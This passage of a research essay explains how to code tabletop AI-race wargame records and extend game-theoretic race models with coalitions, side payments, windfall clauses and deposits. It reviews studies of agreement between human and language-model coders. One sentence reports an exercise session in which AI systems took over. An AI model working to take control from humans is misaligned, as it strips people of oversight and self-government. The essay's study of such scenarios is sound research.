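| United States | Launches a nuclear strike | China | Public | Nothing | China keeps its cyber lead | The US comes close to collapse | No |
| China | Checks its advanced AI for years, then deploys it | None | Not stated | Nothing | A dice roll makes the system safe | China imposes its rule on the world | Safe |

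Alphabet's research counts as choosing Fast, and China's long checks count as choosing Safe, although China chose Safe after its rival had failed, not before the race began. China's cyber build-up and its attack appear only as changes to the odds, like the poaching in the previous section. The United States is the actor in four of the eight entries, but the baseline race includes no government.

The sources for the table disagree. According to the facilitator's summary, Alphabet broke the agreement on its own. But the players for Alphabet and the United States both describe an understanding that the US would look away while Alphabet researched cyber weapons, because China was about to win the game through its cyber lead. The US player adds that Alphabet then went well beyond this understanding. A coder would need both the summary and the players' accounts to record the secret deal, which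 the summary omits, and the nuclear strike, which the US player describes only as defending Alphabet while it made its attempt.

Coders need a rule for conflicting sources before they start. A reasonable rule is to use the facilitator's account for what happened in the game world, use the players' accounts for what they agreed among themselves, and mark any entry that rests on a single source.

The field for the facilitator's ruling explains two moves that would otherwise look purely strategic. China's player considered only untraceable cyberattacks until the facilitator said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. Alphabet's player wanted to do the forbidden research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether the research stayed hidden, and that an open breach was less realistic.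 A coder who wrote only "Alphabet openly defies the agreement" would record a misunderstanding of the rules as a strategic choice.

Motives are also hard to code. While copying out a new draft of the agreement, China's player left out a line under which China would have promised not to hack and given up a point of cyber power. The US player, short of time, signed without noticing. China's player later described the omission both as neglect and as an example of being sneaky. The safest entry records that China submitted a draft without the line and the US signed it, and leaves the motive to a separate note.

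### From open coding to a codebook

The table above comes from open coding, a first pass in which coders read a few records and describe each act in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Two people doing this will disagree a great deal. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), human coders who worked this way reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They handled difficult sentences well but often overcomplicated simple ones.

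Disagreement between coders is useful at this stage. If one coder labels China's attack on Alphabet "sabotage" and another labels it "enforcing the treaty", both labels may fit, and they have found a distinction that a model might need.

The coders then merge their labels into a codebook. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026), a study of how players respond to game characters run by language models, describes this step for written survey answers. Two coders separately labelled about 15% of the answers, then met to settle how to divide an answer that gave several reasons, which labels to merge or split, and what to do with vague answers. They then coded all the answers independently, compared their labels, and discussed the differences. With strategy games, it makes sense to use whole games as the trial sample, because a move in the fifth turn is hard to label without the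 first four.

A codebook entry needs a definition, inclusions, exclusions and an example. Here is an invented one for a move that the previous section discussed:

**Delay of deployment** applies when a team that could deploy an advanced system this turn decides to wait and gives safety as a reason. It does not apply if the system is unfinished, or if an attack or a dice roll prevents deployment. Coders also note whether any rival could still finish first. China's years of checks in the published session are a borderline example.

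The borderline example seems to contradict the facilitators' recollection that no team delayed deployment over safety. If this session was among their 43 games, they either forgot it or did not count it, perhaps because no rival was left to overtake China. A written definition of such a delay would have settled which of these happened.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) shows how strict such definitions can be. In the experiment, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either an AI chatbot or another person, and most of them could chat with their partner. The researchers gave each statement one of nine strategy labels. "Always cooperate" applied only if the speaker stated an unconditional rule, so a proposal to cooperate in the current round did not count. Coders used an "unspecified" label if a speaker promised to react to a defection without explaining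 how.

Strategy games need the same kind of exclusions but a different source of labels. Anwar and Georgalos took their labels from the strategies named in game theory so that they could compare what people said with what the theory allows. A modeller looking for omitted moves cannot do this, because every omitted move would go unlabelled. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 97% of the statements between two human players fell under "no identifiable strategy", mostly because the messages were very short. A codebook for strategy games should take its labels from the records and keep the model's nearest action in a separate column, as in the table above. It also needs an "other" label, and somebody has to reread everything under it after each game.

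### Coding again and measuring agreement

With the codebook finished, two coders label the same units again, this time without seeing each other's labels or any information that might sway them. Anwar and Georgalos hid the experimental condition, the speaker's identity, and the players' actions and outcomes. In a strategy game, the most important thing to hide is the ending, because a coder who knows that a treaty collapsed is likely to read deceit into earlier assurances. The "what followed" field requires knowledge of the ending, so coders should fill it in only after they have finalized the other fields.

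Coders still need some context. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a conversational AI agent, coders saw each turn of a conversation with the two turns before it. They first coded 40 turns as practice, compared their codes and revised the codebook where they disagreed.

Simple percentages overstate how well coders agree, because two people labelling at random would sometimes match. For example, if two coders marked which of 100 units contain a theft of research secrets, they would be likely to match on some units by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

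| | Second coder marks theft | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder marks theft** | 20 | 8 |
| **First coder does not** | 7 | 65 |

The coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 units, so observed agreement is 0.85. To find the agreement that chance would produce, suppose that each coder kept the same overall rate of marking but chose units at random. The first coder marks 28 units and the second marks 27. Both would mark a given unit with probability 0.28 × 0.27 = 0.08, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.53. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

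κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.62.

On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial", so 0.62 only just qualifies. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study of tutoring conversations, two trained coders reached 0.78, 0.73 and 0.70 on three sets of labels after long discussions of borderline cases. Their combined kappa was 0.89. Because an overall kappa can be high when those for individual labels are lower, it is better to report one for each label.

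Kappa falls sharply when a move is rare, as many omitted moves will be. Suppose the two coders both mark only 2 units, the first alone marks 8, the second alone marks 7, and neither marks the other 83. They still agree on 85 units, but chance agreement is now 0.83 and kappa drops to 0.13. Anwar and Georgalos found an extreme case with a label for predictions about the partner's behaviour. Their two human coders agreed on 98.5% of the statements, but kappa was slightly below zero because almost all of the agreement was on statements that neither coder gave the label. Anwar and Georgalos declined to interpret the label.

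Some researchers respond by reporting an adjusted kappa that ignores how common a label is. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* reports it alongside the ordinary kappa. For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which is 0.70 in both invented examples. In the second example, this mostly reflects agreement that units contain no theft. The coders both marked only 2 of the 17 units that at least one of them marked, and those are the units a modeller cares about. For rare moves, it is more useful to report that count and then have both coders reread the 15 disputed units.

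Coders can double-code a sample of the records instead of all of them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* double-coded about 1% of its material and notes that the precision of an agreement estimate depends on the number of units the coders share, not on their share of the total. A small random sample works for common labels, but if a move occurs in 2% of units, a sample of 100 will contain only about two examples. Anwar and Georgalos drew 150 representative episodes of conversation and added 50 chosen because they were difficult or strategically informative. A similar mixture would suit strategy games.

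### Counting games, not mentions

A count of labelled passages mostly measures how much people talk. For example, in one of ten games a lively team might discuss bribing a rival's staff 30 times, while in each of six others a team considers delaying deployment and mentions it once. Bribery would then have five times as many mentions as delay, even though delay came up in six times as many games.

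The game is a better unit of analysis than the passage because passages from the same game are not independent. The same few players produce them, and each move responds to earlier ones. Anwar and Georgalos face a similar problem because their participants speak many times, so they group each participant's statements in their statistical tests.

The coder records yes or no for each label in each game. The rate for a label should be calculated only from games in which the event could have happened. For example, a treaty can break down only in a game that has one, so the breach rate should be the share of games with a treaty in which the treaty broke down. A later section covers how many games a modeller needs before trusting such a rate.

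### How the Intelligence Rising facilitators collected their findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead based their findings mainly on the three facilitators' memories of 43 games, which came to almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the date, the participants, any changes to the rules, and a narrative of the key events in the early, middle, late and final stages. The facilitator also ranked the presence of eleven themes, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed 17 forms, leaving 26 games without one. They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

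The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each of the three facilitators a document containing only their own completed forms. Working alone, each facilitator listed answers to three questions, one of which asked for recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviours. In a session that Saeri led, the answers were posted as notes on an online whiteboard, and the facilitators together sorted them into groups, named the groups and added further observations. This produced twelve groups for the question about storylines.

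This is structured recollection, which shares some strengths with coding. The facilitators wrote their lists separately before they talked, and someone who had not run the games led the process. They also knew about secret moves that a transcript of the main room would lack. But they did not divide any record into units, and nobody applied a codebook to the same material twice, so kappa cannot be calculated. The groups came from a joint discussion among people who had regularly exchanged lessons for years, and the paper acknowledges that their reflections are not independent.

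The method loses counts. A reader cannot turn "quite a few games" with an attack on the leader, or "a large minority" with direct competition between states, into rates, or tell whether the same games had both. The method also loses the order of moves, since a group labelled "espionage" does not show which theft led to which attack. Memory favours dramatic games, so a quiet session from 2020 without a form was more likely to be overlooked than a vivid one from 2024.

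Two people who had not run the games could still code the 17 narratives blind and compare the results with the twelve groups. Judging by the published session, they would miss some private deals, because facilitators' summaries can leave them out. The three facilitators' own totals of 20, 19 and 15 games add up to 54, so as many as eleven of the 43 games may have had a second facilitator. In future games with two facilitators, each could fill in the form separately, which would directly measure how far two trained observers of the same game agree.

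### Programs and language models as coders

Hand coding is slow, and a single four-hour game can produce hundreds of units to code. Two recent studies of the prisoner's dilemma automated the coding and checked it in different ways.

Anwar and Georgalos wrote a conventional 357-line program that searches for word patterns. A language model helped to draft the patterns but did not assign any of the labels in the results. To test the program, they used the 200 episodes mentioned above, which gave 386 sets of statements, each by one speaker. Each researcher coded all the sets independently, and the two then settled their disagreements. They split the episodes in half at random, developed the program's rules on the first half only, and used the second half once, for the test. Testing the rules on the same passages used to refine them would have overstated the program's performance.

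On the held-out half, the program matched the agreed human label in 87.4% of cases (kappa 0.762). The two humans had matched each other in 77.3% of cases (kappa 0.601) before settling their differences. This comparison somewhat favours the program, because its score is against labels that two people had discussed and cleaned up, while the human score is between two first attempts. The researchers also report looking at the passages the program had flagged when they settled borderline cases. If they did this before fixing the reference labels, it would have pulled those labels toward the program's answers.

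They also checked whether the study's conclusions change when human labels replace the program's, and most did not. People kept their promises to cooperate under either coding. They carried out threats to punish in 61% of cases under the human labels and 47% under the program's. These samples are small (23 and 19 cases), but both rates are far below the rate for promises. Strategy games allow a similar comparison between what players say and what they do, because a coder can check a promise made during negotiation against the written order the same team hands in a few minutes later.

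The other study used language models as the only coders. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against one another and against simple programs. The models wrote a short reason for every move, 31,949 in all. The researchers had two other models (versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude) label a random sample of 3,194. The labels recorded whether each reason mentioned how long the game might last and whether it included a guess about the opponent's type. The two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.79.

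This kappa is higher than the human figure in the study by Anwar and Georgalos, but it measures something else. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe no human coding of the same passages, so their kappa shows that two models apply the labels alike, but not that they apply them correctly. Suppose that 20 of 100 units contain a theft, and that both models mark those 20 and also mistake the same 15 units of ordinary hiring for theft. Their kappa is 1, although 15 of their 35 marks are wrong. Versions of the same two models had also played in the tournaments, so the coders may have shared habits of expression with the texts they were judging.

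Models from different companies can share a bias. In Foster's (2026) *Do Language Models Mix?*, six models from several makers played a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. Raising the first player's prize for one of the two options doesn't change the other player's incentives, so in equilibrium the first player still chooses that option half the time. All six models chose it far more often. At the largest prize, they picked it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of human subjects who did so in an earlier experiment. Foster's models were making choices, not labelling text, so this doesn't prove that they would make the same coding errors, but it does show that six models can agree almost unanimously and still be far from the correct answer.

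Foster also found that models often chose whichever option came first when the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either. One model did so in all 1,440 of its replies in one role. Anyone using a model to code game records should therefore shuffle the order of the labels in the instructions and see whether the results change.

Human labels are also an imperfect check. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), which compares an online forum for people with one for AI agents, a language model judged whether posts were gossip. Its kappa was 0.74 with one human coder and 0.44 with another, and the two humans' kappa with each other was 0.53. With only one human coder, whether the model seemed reliable would have depended on which coder was hired. The study relies on differences between the two forums that are much larger than this noise, which is also a good approach for anyone counting moves in a few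 dozen games.

The choice of test passages also affects the score. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* had two models label all 17,930 turns in its records, but compared their labels with human labels only on turns where the two human coders had agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Omitted moves are more likely to be in passages on which human coders disagree, so the score on the easier turns is weak evidence of how well a model would find them. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* similarly found that language models stayed closer to the reference labels than humans did on simple sentences, while humans did better on difficult ones.

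*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) cites work in which ChatGPT matched the accuracy of human coders, but warns that such models may favour dominant ways of using language over dialects and culturally specific styles. In a game with international players, a model might therefore read an indirect refusal as consent and record a treaty the players never made. A sensible approach is to let a model label routine moves in bulk and have people read everything it marks as "other", along with a random sample of the rest from each group of players.

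### Records that outsiders cannot read

Much of this work depends on records that few researchers can get. Many policy games run under confidentiality rules so that officials and company staff can speak freely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark that knowledge about wargames tends to stay inside the military universities and think tanks that run them. Of their own 43 games, 22 were paid workshops, and the clients may not want outsiders to read what their staff proposed.

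Coding can get around part of the confidentiality problem, because an entry such as "China attacks Alphabet" names a team and not the person playing it. An organisation could have two of its own staff code a transcript, then publish the entries and the kappas but not the transcript. Outsiders could then use the moves in a model, although they would have to trust the coders' reading of the text. Coding protects players less in small games. If a company's safety team plays with one person in each role, its members will know who proposed breaking the treaty, and their managers may know too.

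## Coalitions and side payments

A coded record of Intelligence Rising would contain many entries in which one team joins another or gives it something in return for help. The baseline race can represent neither, but adding blocs and side payments would cover most of these entries. A bloc is two or more actors that choose their moves together against the rest. A side payment is money, computing power, market access or policy favours that one actor gives another in return for making a particular choice.

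### Blocs and bargains in the games

Blocs typically formed along national lines in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues facilitated. The Chinese teams tended to plan together from the start. The US government's players spent the early turns persuading American technology firms to join forces or at least agree on a strategy, and often had to offer something in return, such as lighter regulation. The facilitators do not find this surprising, since the firms' research capacity and spare cash grew to match or exceed the government's. By the middle of the game, partners were setting up joint organisations, such as an American industry body for safety research.

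Some US firms refused to develop autonomous weapons for the government. Others agreed in return for resources or favourable policy, and often did the research in secret as part of the deal. Members of a bloc also shared cyber power. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research. Labs and states that feared a theft could then use an action to pool their defences, though thefts sometimes still succeeded on a dice roll.

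In one session of another tabletop game, the AI Futures exercise, the US government took the danger of an AI takeover seriously and proposed an international pause. China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the long-run future, because otherwise the United States would probably win the race. China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal. The pause held, and the human players won easily.

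In another session, the Chinese government had these fears, while the US government and the leading lab were much less worried. China had less computing power and less influence, and it could offer nothing that would persuade a rival that was ahead and unworried. The AI systems won. This account comes from one participant. The session also started only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to negotiate.

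### Two ways to model a coalition

The simpler treatment merges the members of a bloc into a single player with one payoff and one set of choices. This suits the Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising better than the American ones, whose firms could refuse their government (see the second section).

The fuller treatment adds a stage in which the actors choose whom to join before the race starts. To find what each possible group would get, a modeller has to solve the race once for every way the actors could group themselves. The actors then choose by comparing these values.

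Adding a third lab, C, to the baseline race is enough to show how this works. Each lab has a speed of 1 if it is Safe and 4 if it is Fast, and its chance of winning is its share of the total speed. With only two labs, a Fast lab still beats a Safe one with probability 0.8. The prize is still 100, and a Fast winner still causes a disaster with probability 0.25.

If all three labs go Fast, each wins a third of the time and avoids disaster in three cases out of four, for an expected payoff of 25. A lab that switched to Safe would win only one race in nine and get 11.1. If the other two are Safe, a lab gets 4/6 × 75 = 50 from Fast and 33.3 from Safe. If one of the others is Fast and one is Safe, it gets 33.3 from Fast and 16.7 from Safe. Fast is better in every case, so all three labs choose Fast.

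Suppose labs A and B form a bloc that sets both their speeds and adds up their payoffs. Lab C still does better with Fast whatever the bloc does, so the bloc chooses Fast for both its members too. That gives it 8/12 × 75 = 50, compared with 44.4 if only one member is Fast and 33.3 if both are Safe.

| Who decides together | Speeds in equilibrium | Value of each group | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
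| Nobody | All Fast | 25, 25 and 25 | 25% |
| A and B | All Fast | 50 for the bloc, 25 for C | 25% |
| A, B and C | All Safe | 100 | 0 |

The bloc of two changes nothing, because its members share 50, the same total as when they had 25 each. If C were Safe, the bloc would get 66.7 whatever speeds its members chose, so it would lose nothing by being Safe too. It races only because of C. An agreement among all three labs is worth 100 and is the only one that removes the danger.

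Adding a coalition to a race model may not change the outcome, even if alliances are common in the game records. Before adding one, a modeller should check whether it includes everyone who could win. The national blocs in Intelligence Rising did not, because each faced a rival bloc.

A merger's effect also depends on what the modeller assumes about the merged lab. If A and B close one of their two projects and run at speed 4 instead of 8, they only match C's speed and get 37.5 between them. That is less than the 50 they had as separate labs, so they would refuse to merge. If sharing research raises their speed to 12, they get 12/16 × 75 = 56.25 and C gets 18.75. They would then merge, but the chance of disaster would still be 25%.

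The model in *Racing to the Precipice* leads to a different result because its teams can choose any level of safety. With full enmity and a capability ceiling of 1, each of three teams chooses a safety level of 1/3, by the formula from the first section. If two of them merge into one ordinary team, safety rises to 1/2. The pair's combined expected payoff rises from 0.22 to 0.25, while the outside team's rises from 0.11 to 0.25, so each team would rather the other two merge.

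### Outside options

An actor's outside option is what it can expect to get if it rejects a deal, and it will accept only a deal that gives it more. In the three-lab race, the labs get 75 in total from racing and 100 from a joint agreement, so the agreement gives them an extra 25 to divide.

A lab's payoff from refusing to sign depends on how the other two respond. If they stay Safe, the refusing lab goes Fast and gets 50. All three labs could expect this, and no division of the total of 100 gives each of them 50. If the other two abandon the agreement, the refusing lab gets only 25, which is worse than an equal split of 33.3. The threat to abandon the agreement is believable because two labs facing a Fast rival get 50 between them by racing and only 33.3 by staying Safe. An agreement that takes effect only when all three labs have signed is therefore easier to reach than one that binds whichever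 labs join.

Outside options also help explain why the two AI Futures sessions went so differently. In the second section's example, lab A has poached some of B's researchers and wins 60% of races at equal speed. Racing gives A 45 and B 30, while mutual Safe gives them 60 and 40. Any division of that total of 100 that leaves A with more than 45 and B with more than 30 is better than racing for both labs. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep almost 70.

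Now suppose A is convinced Fast systems are harmless. It values racing at 60, the same as mutual Safe, so it gains nothing from a pause. Lab B, which still fears a disaster, would give up at most 10 of its 40 for a pause. If A won 90% of races at equal speed and both labs would still race, B could give up only 2.5. The deal can fail because the leader doesn't see the danger, even if both sides bargain well and keep their word.

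### Sharing the prize with the loser

Side payments can change the two-lab race without a merger. Suppose the winner gives the loser a share w of the prize if no disaster occurs. This changes the payoffs only when the labs choose different speeds. If they choose the same speed, each is equally likely to pay and to receive, so the payoffs stay at 50 for mutual Safe and 37.5 for mutual Fast.

If A is Fast and B is Safe, A wins 60 on average and B wins 20. A now keeps 60(1 − w) of its own winnings and receives 20w of B's, for a total of 60 − 40w. B gets the rest, 20 + 40w.

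Mutual Safe is an equilibrium if a lab cannot gain by switching to Fast against a Safe rival:

50 ≥ 60 − 40w, which means w ≥ 0.25.

For Safe to be better against a Fast rival too, it has to beat 37.5:

20 + 40w > 37.5, which means w > 0.4375.

So a promise of a quarter of the prize is enough to make mutual Safe an equilibrium. Up to about w = 0.44, mutual Fast is also an equilibrium, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At w = 0.3, for example, a Safe lab gets 50 against a Safe rival but only 32 against a Fast one. Above 0.44, a lab does better with Safe whatever its rival does.

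A smaller share is enough if only a Safe loser can collect it. A Fast lab that loses then gets nothing, so Fast against Safe yields 60 − 60w, while Safe against Fast yields 20 + 60w. The two thresholds drop to about 0.17 and 0.29. But someone has to check whether the loser was Safe or Fast, and a lab could hide that.

These payments work because they reduce what a lab loses by coming second. The weapons deals in Intelligence Rising didn't do this. When a government gives a firm resources in return for weapons, the firm becomes richer and perhaps faster, but no less keen to beat its rivals. A modeller who finds side payments in a game record has to check what the payer got in return.

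### The windfall clause

In a windfall clause, a firm promises to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to see whether it would also make the race safer. The money goes to good causes rather than to the losing firm, but like a payment between rivals, it can reduce the gap between winning and losing.

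The clause adds two quantities to the model. One is the pledge p, the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other is donation enmity, g here, which measures how bad a firm considers the donation on a scale where 0 is as good as winning the money itself and 1 is as bad as a disaster. A successful winner now gets 1 − p × g instead of 1. A loser's payoff also changes, because it dislikes the winner's share by the old enmity e and the donated share by g. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − p) × e. Measured against the reduced prize, a firm behaves as if its enmity were

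(1 − p) × e / (1 − p × g).

Bova and colleagues concentrate on the version of the race in which every team knows everyone's capability. The leader then takes as much care as it can while staying ahead, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.25, so safety is 0.5. If firms have pledged half the prize and g is 0.4, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and safety rises to 0.8. If g is 1, effective enmity stays at 0.5 and the pledge achieves nothing, so a clause makes the race safer only if the firms care about the causes it pays for.

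Firms also have to want to sign. Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms with e = 0.5 and a capability ceiling of 2. Without a clause, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of about 0.58 for each firm. If the firms pledge the entire prize, they have nothing left to race for and both choose full safety, so each expects a payoff of 1 − g. Signing is therefore better if g is below about 0.42. This limit is higher with more firms, closer capabilities or greater enmity, because the race without a clause is then worse. With a ceiling of 1 and full enmity, the limit is 0.83.

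Firms that don't sign would still benefit from the others' restraint, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, a rule they borrow from research on assurance contracts. The same arrangement worked for the three labs above.

Their claim that firms would rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead is less secure. They base it on how often a leader who knows its position would accept some clause, compared with firms that don't yet know theirs. This comparison doesn't show whether the leader would keep a pledge it has already made. In their main example, with everything pledged and g = 0.4, the leader gets 0.6. Without the clause it gets its own safety level, which exceeds 0.6 if its lead is above 0.3. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 differ by more than 0.3 in 72% of cases, so the leader would usually gain by leaving. In the more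 dangerous race with a ceiling of 1 and full enmity, only 16% of leaders would. The clause seems to hold best where firms are nearly level, and worst where one firm is far enough ahead to be safe without it.

Bova and colleagues also defer the cases of several winners and of competitors that are not firms to later work. Both cases matter for applying the result to Intelligence Rising, where teams often finished together and half were governments.

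### When waiting gives no protection

The payments so far give a lab a better reason to choose Safe. Tan studies a later decision, when a player already has a system and has to choose between deploying it and letting its rival go first. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, no matter who deployed it. The player that goes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

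Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and leading is better once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. The survival threshold is the value above which deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader:

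(I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π).

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.75, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is 13.3 and the survival threshold is 46.7. A system worth 40 lies between them, in what Tan calls the suicide region. Deploying it gives the leader 30 − 25 − 10 = −5. Following gives −25, so each player rushes to deploy at an expected loss. If D doubles to 200, the survival threshold rises to 80 but the preemption threshold stays at 13.3, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making either player more careful.

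This result depends on the outside option, which in Tan's model is letting a rival deploy an equally risky system. If both players could wait, each would get 0, which is better than −5, but Tan assumes that the race has gone too far for that. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate and a severe enough catastrophe makes restraint stable. Restraint is also stable in the baseline race when the chance of disaster is high enough. A modeller therefore has to decide which outside option fits the moment in the game. The closing minutes of Intelligence Rising, when rivals are about to finish, look more like Tan's model than the early turns do.

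A player that believes it is more cautious than its rival has more reason to preempt. If it thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.75 and its rival's with probability 0.65, going first seems to reduce its expected damage by 0.1 × 100 = 10. That cancels the cost of deployment, so the preemption threshold falls to zero. A side payment would then have to outweigh the player's fear of its rival as well as its wish to win.

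Sharing the prize raises the preemption threshold. Tan calculates the share at which it reaches the level that would be best for both players together:

S = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D).

In the example, the necessary share is 25/60, or about 0.42. At that share, both thresholds equal 80 and the suicide region disappears. With D at 200, the necessary share is 0.45, and it approaches one half as D grows, so in this model only a nearly equal split removes the pressure to go first.

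### Deals that speed up the race

Alliances between labs can also make a race more dangerous, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes taxing them for the added danger. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their actions do to others. The paper is a single-author preprint that builds on an earlier version of Tan's paper, and it contains proofs but no data from labs or games.

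Two labs that share computing power, data and research results raise the value of both their systems. They split the total gain equally, which is (k − 1) times their combined value, where k is greater than 1. In the same example, if two systems are worth 10 each and k = 1.5, each lab gains 5 and reaches 15, which is above the preemption threshold of 13.3 and far below the survival threshold of 46.7. Neither lab wanted to deploy before the deal, but both do afterwards, at an expected loss.

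Kapelko's remedy is a matchmaker who finds suitable partners, charges a fee for each deal, and spends the money on safety research. Safety then improves faster, which lowers the survival threshold until the suicide region closes. Four conditions have to hold:

- The fee must be lower than what it would cost the labs to find and police a deal by themselves.
- It must also be lower than their joint gain, or they won't cooperate at all.
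- It must equal the extra expected damage from the faster race.
- Being shut out of future deals must cost a lab more than it would save by going around the matchmaker.

Kapelko also assumes a steady minimum flow of deals, a fixed fee and a fixed rate at which money turns into safety. A loser must get some share of the prize, but less than half, and only a limited part of the safety money may speed up capability. Under these assumptions, the region closes in finite time. Launching the scheme early is important because a lab's system may become valuable enough to deploy before the region has closed. When safety research starts from a low base, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait only by a factor of about 1.4.

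This relies on a strong assumption about the loser's share. In Tan's strict winner-takes-all case, the region never closes while any risk remains. If the loser gets 10% in the example above, π has to rise from 0.75 to almost 0.99.

The second and third conditions can also conflict, because the correct fee grows with D and the labs' gain from cooperating doesn't. Kapelko expects the gain to far exceed any reasonable fee, but an example with invented numbers gives a different result. Suppose it has taken five years of safety research to reach π = 0.75 and the value of each system grows by 50% a year. In Kapelko's formula, the deal brings deployment forward by two years, and each year adds about 6.9 to expected damage. The fee should therefore be 13.9, but the labs gain only 10 from cooperating, so they would refuse and the safety fund would stay empty. Changing k doesn't help, because the fee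 and the gain change in proportion. The example suggests that the fee may be hardest to collect where the possible catastrophe is largest.

Kapelko pays more attention to another way the scheme could fail. Some safety research also makes systems more capable, and it is hard to tell in advance which projects will. If this leakage exceeds a critical level, the fund loses its race against the leading lab however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In a stricter version of the calculation, a large enough flow of deals does more harm than good if there is any leakage at all. Kapelko proposes funding only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, but concedes that researchers have no agreed way to measure this for some kinds of work.

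Intelligence Rising raises doubts about the first condition too. Kapelko assumes that labs rarely cooperate directly because matching assets, settling ownership and checking compliance cost so much. Teams in the game made deals directly, without a matchmaker, but the game leaves out most of the legal work. The game does support Kapelko's point that governments would prevent many deals between American and Chinese labs. A matchmaker limited to pairs of labs within one national bloc would speed up that bloc, and the game gives some reason to expect the other bloc to respond.

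### Promises that the winner may not keep

The usual objection to paying the loser is that nobody can make the winner pay. A company or state with the most powerful AI in the world may not care about a court's ruling, and Bova and colleagues accept that it might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, since all of them expect to gain. But firms have this incentive only before the race, because once it is over the winner gains by keeping the money.

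In the baseline race, the value of a promise depends on the share of the prize the labs expect the winner to pay, so doubt reduces that value but doesn't eliminate it. If the labs think there is an even chance of payment, a promise of half the prize is worth the same as a certain quarter, which is just enough to make mutual Safe an equilibrium. For the same promise to make Safe better whatever the rival does, they would need to put the chance of payment above 87.5%. A promise of only a quarter doesn't make mutual Safe an equilibrium if there is any doubt about payment.

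Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the side payment is political. They came to see an agreement that guarantees both sides' autonomy, whoever wins, as critical to a good outcome, because a state that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack first. But China could promise to let Western states build their own advanced systems and then renege after winning. The facilitators think the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and inspect each other's development to verify them, which would require cooperation on each state's most sensitive technology. In their games, negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, usually failed.

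Tan's solution is for the deploying player to place a deposit with an independent custodian beforehand and lose it if it deploys without a safety certificate. In Tan's equations, a deposit of 2D, or 200 in the example, raises the preemption threshold to 80, the best level for the two players combined. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

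Tan writes that an uncertified player loses the deposit whether or not a catastrophe follows, but the equations subtract it only with probability 1 − π. If the player were certain to lose it, a deposit of 50 would have the same effect as one of 200. Even 50 would be five times the cost of deploying the system, and someone would have to hold the money and judge safety without giving in to pressure from either player.

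A deposit also does nothing for the loser, and a player that expects to gain overwhelming power might forfeit it. Tan therefore recommends combining the deposit with a shared prize, but that again depends on the winner keeping its promise.

Paying in advance removes the need for that promise. In the baseline race with both labs Fast, A could pay B to go Safe. B would lose 17.5 and A would gain 22.5, so a payment of 20 would leave both better off. Now B is the one that might cheat, by taking the money and going Fast before anyone has won. The deal is also worse than mutual Safe, since A keeps racing and the chance of disaster falls only from 25% to 20%.

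Coders could use game records to identify which of these problems came up by noting when each payment changed hands and whether the other side had already done its part. A US firm that received computing power before it started on weapons could keep it and do nothing in return. A Chinese government that accepted a pause in exchange for a share of the future had to trust the United States to keep its promise after it had won.

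## Nationalization and other changes in who the players are

When a government pays a lab, as in the deals above, the lab still chooses its own speed. In some games of Intelligence Rising, a government took over a lab. After a takeover, someone with different aims makes the lab's choices, so a modeller can't represent it as a bigger payment.

### How takeovers went in Intelligence Rising

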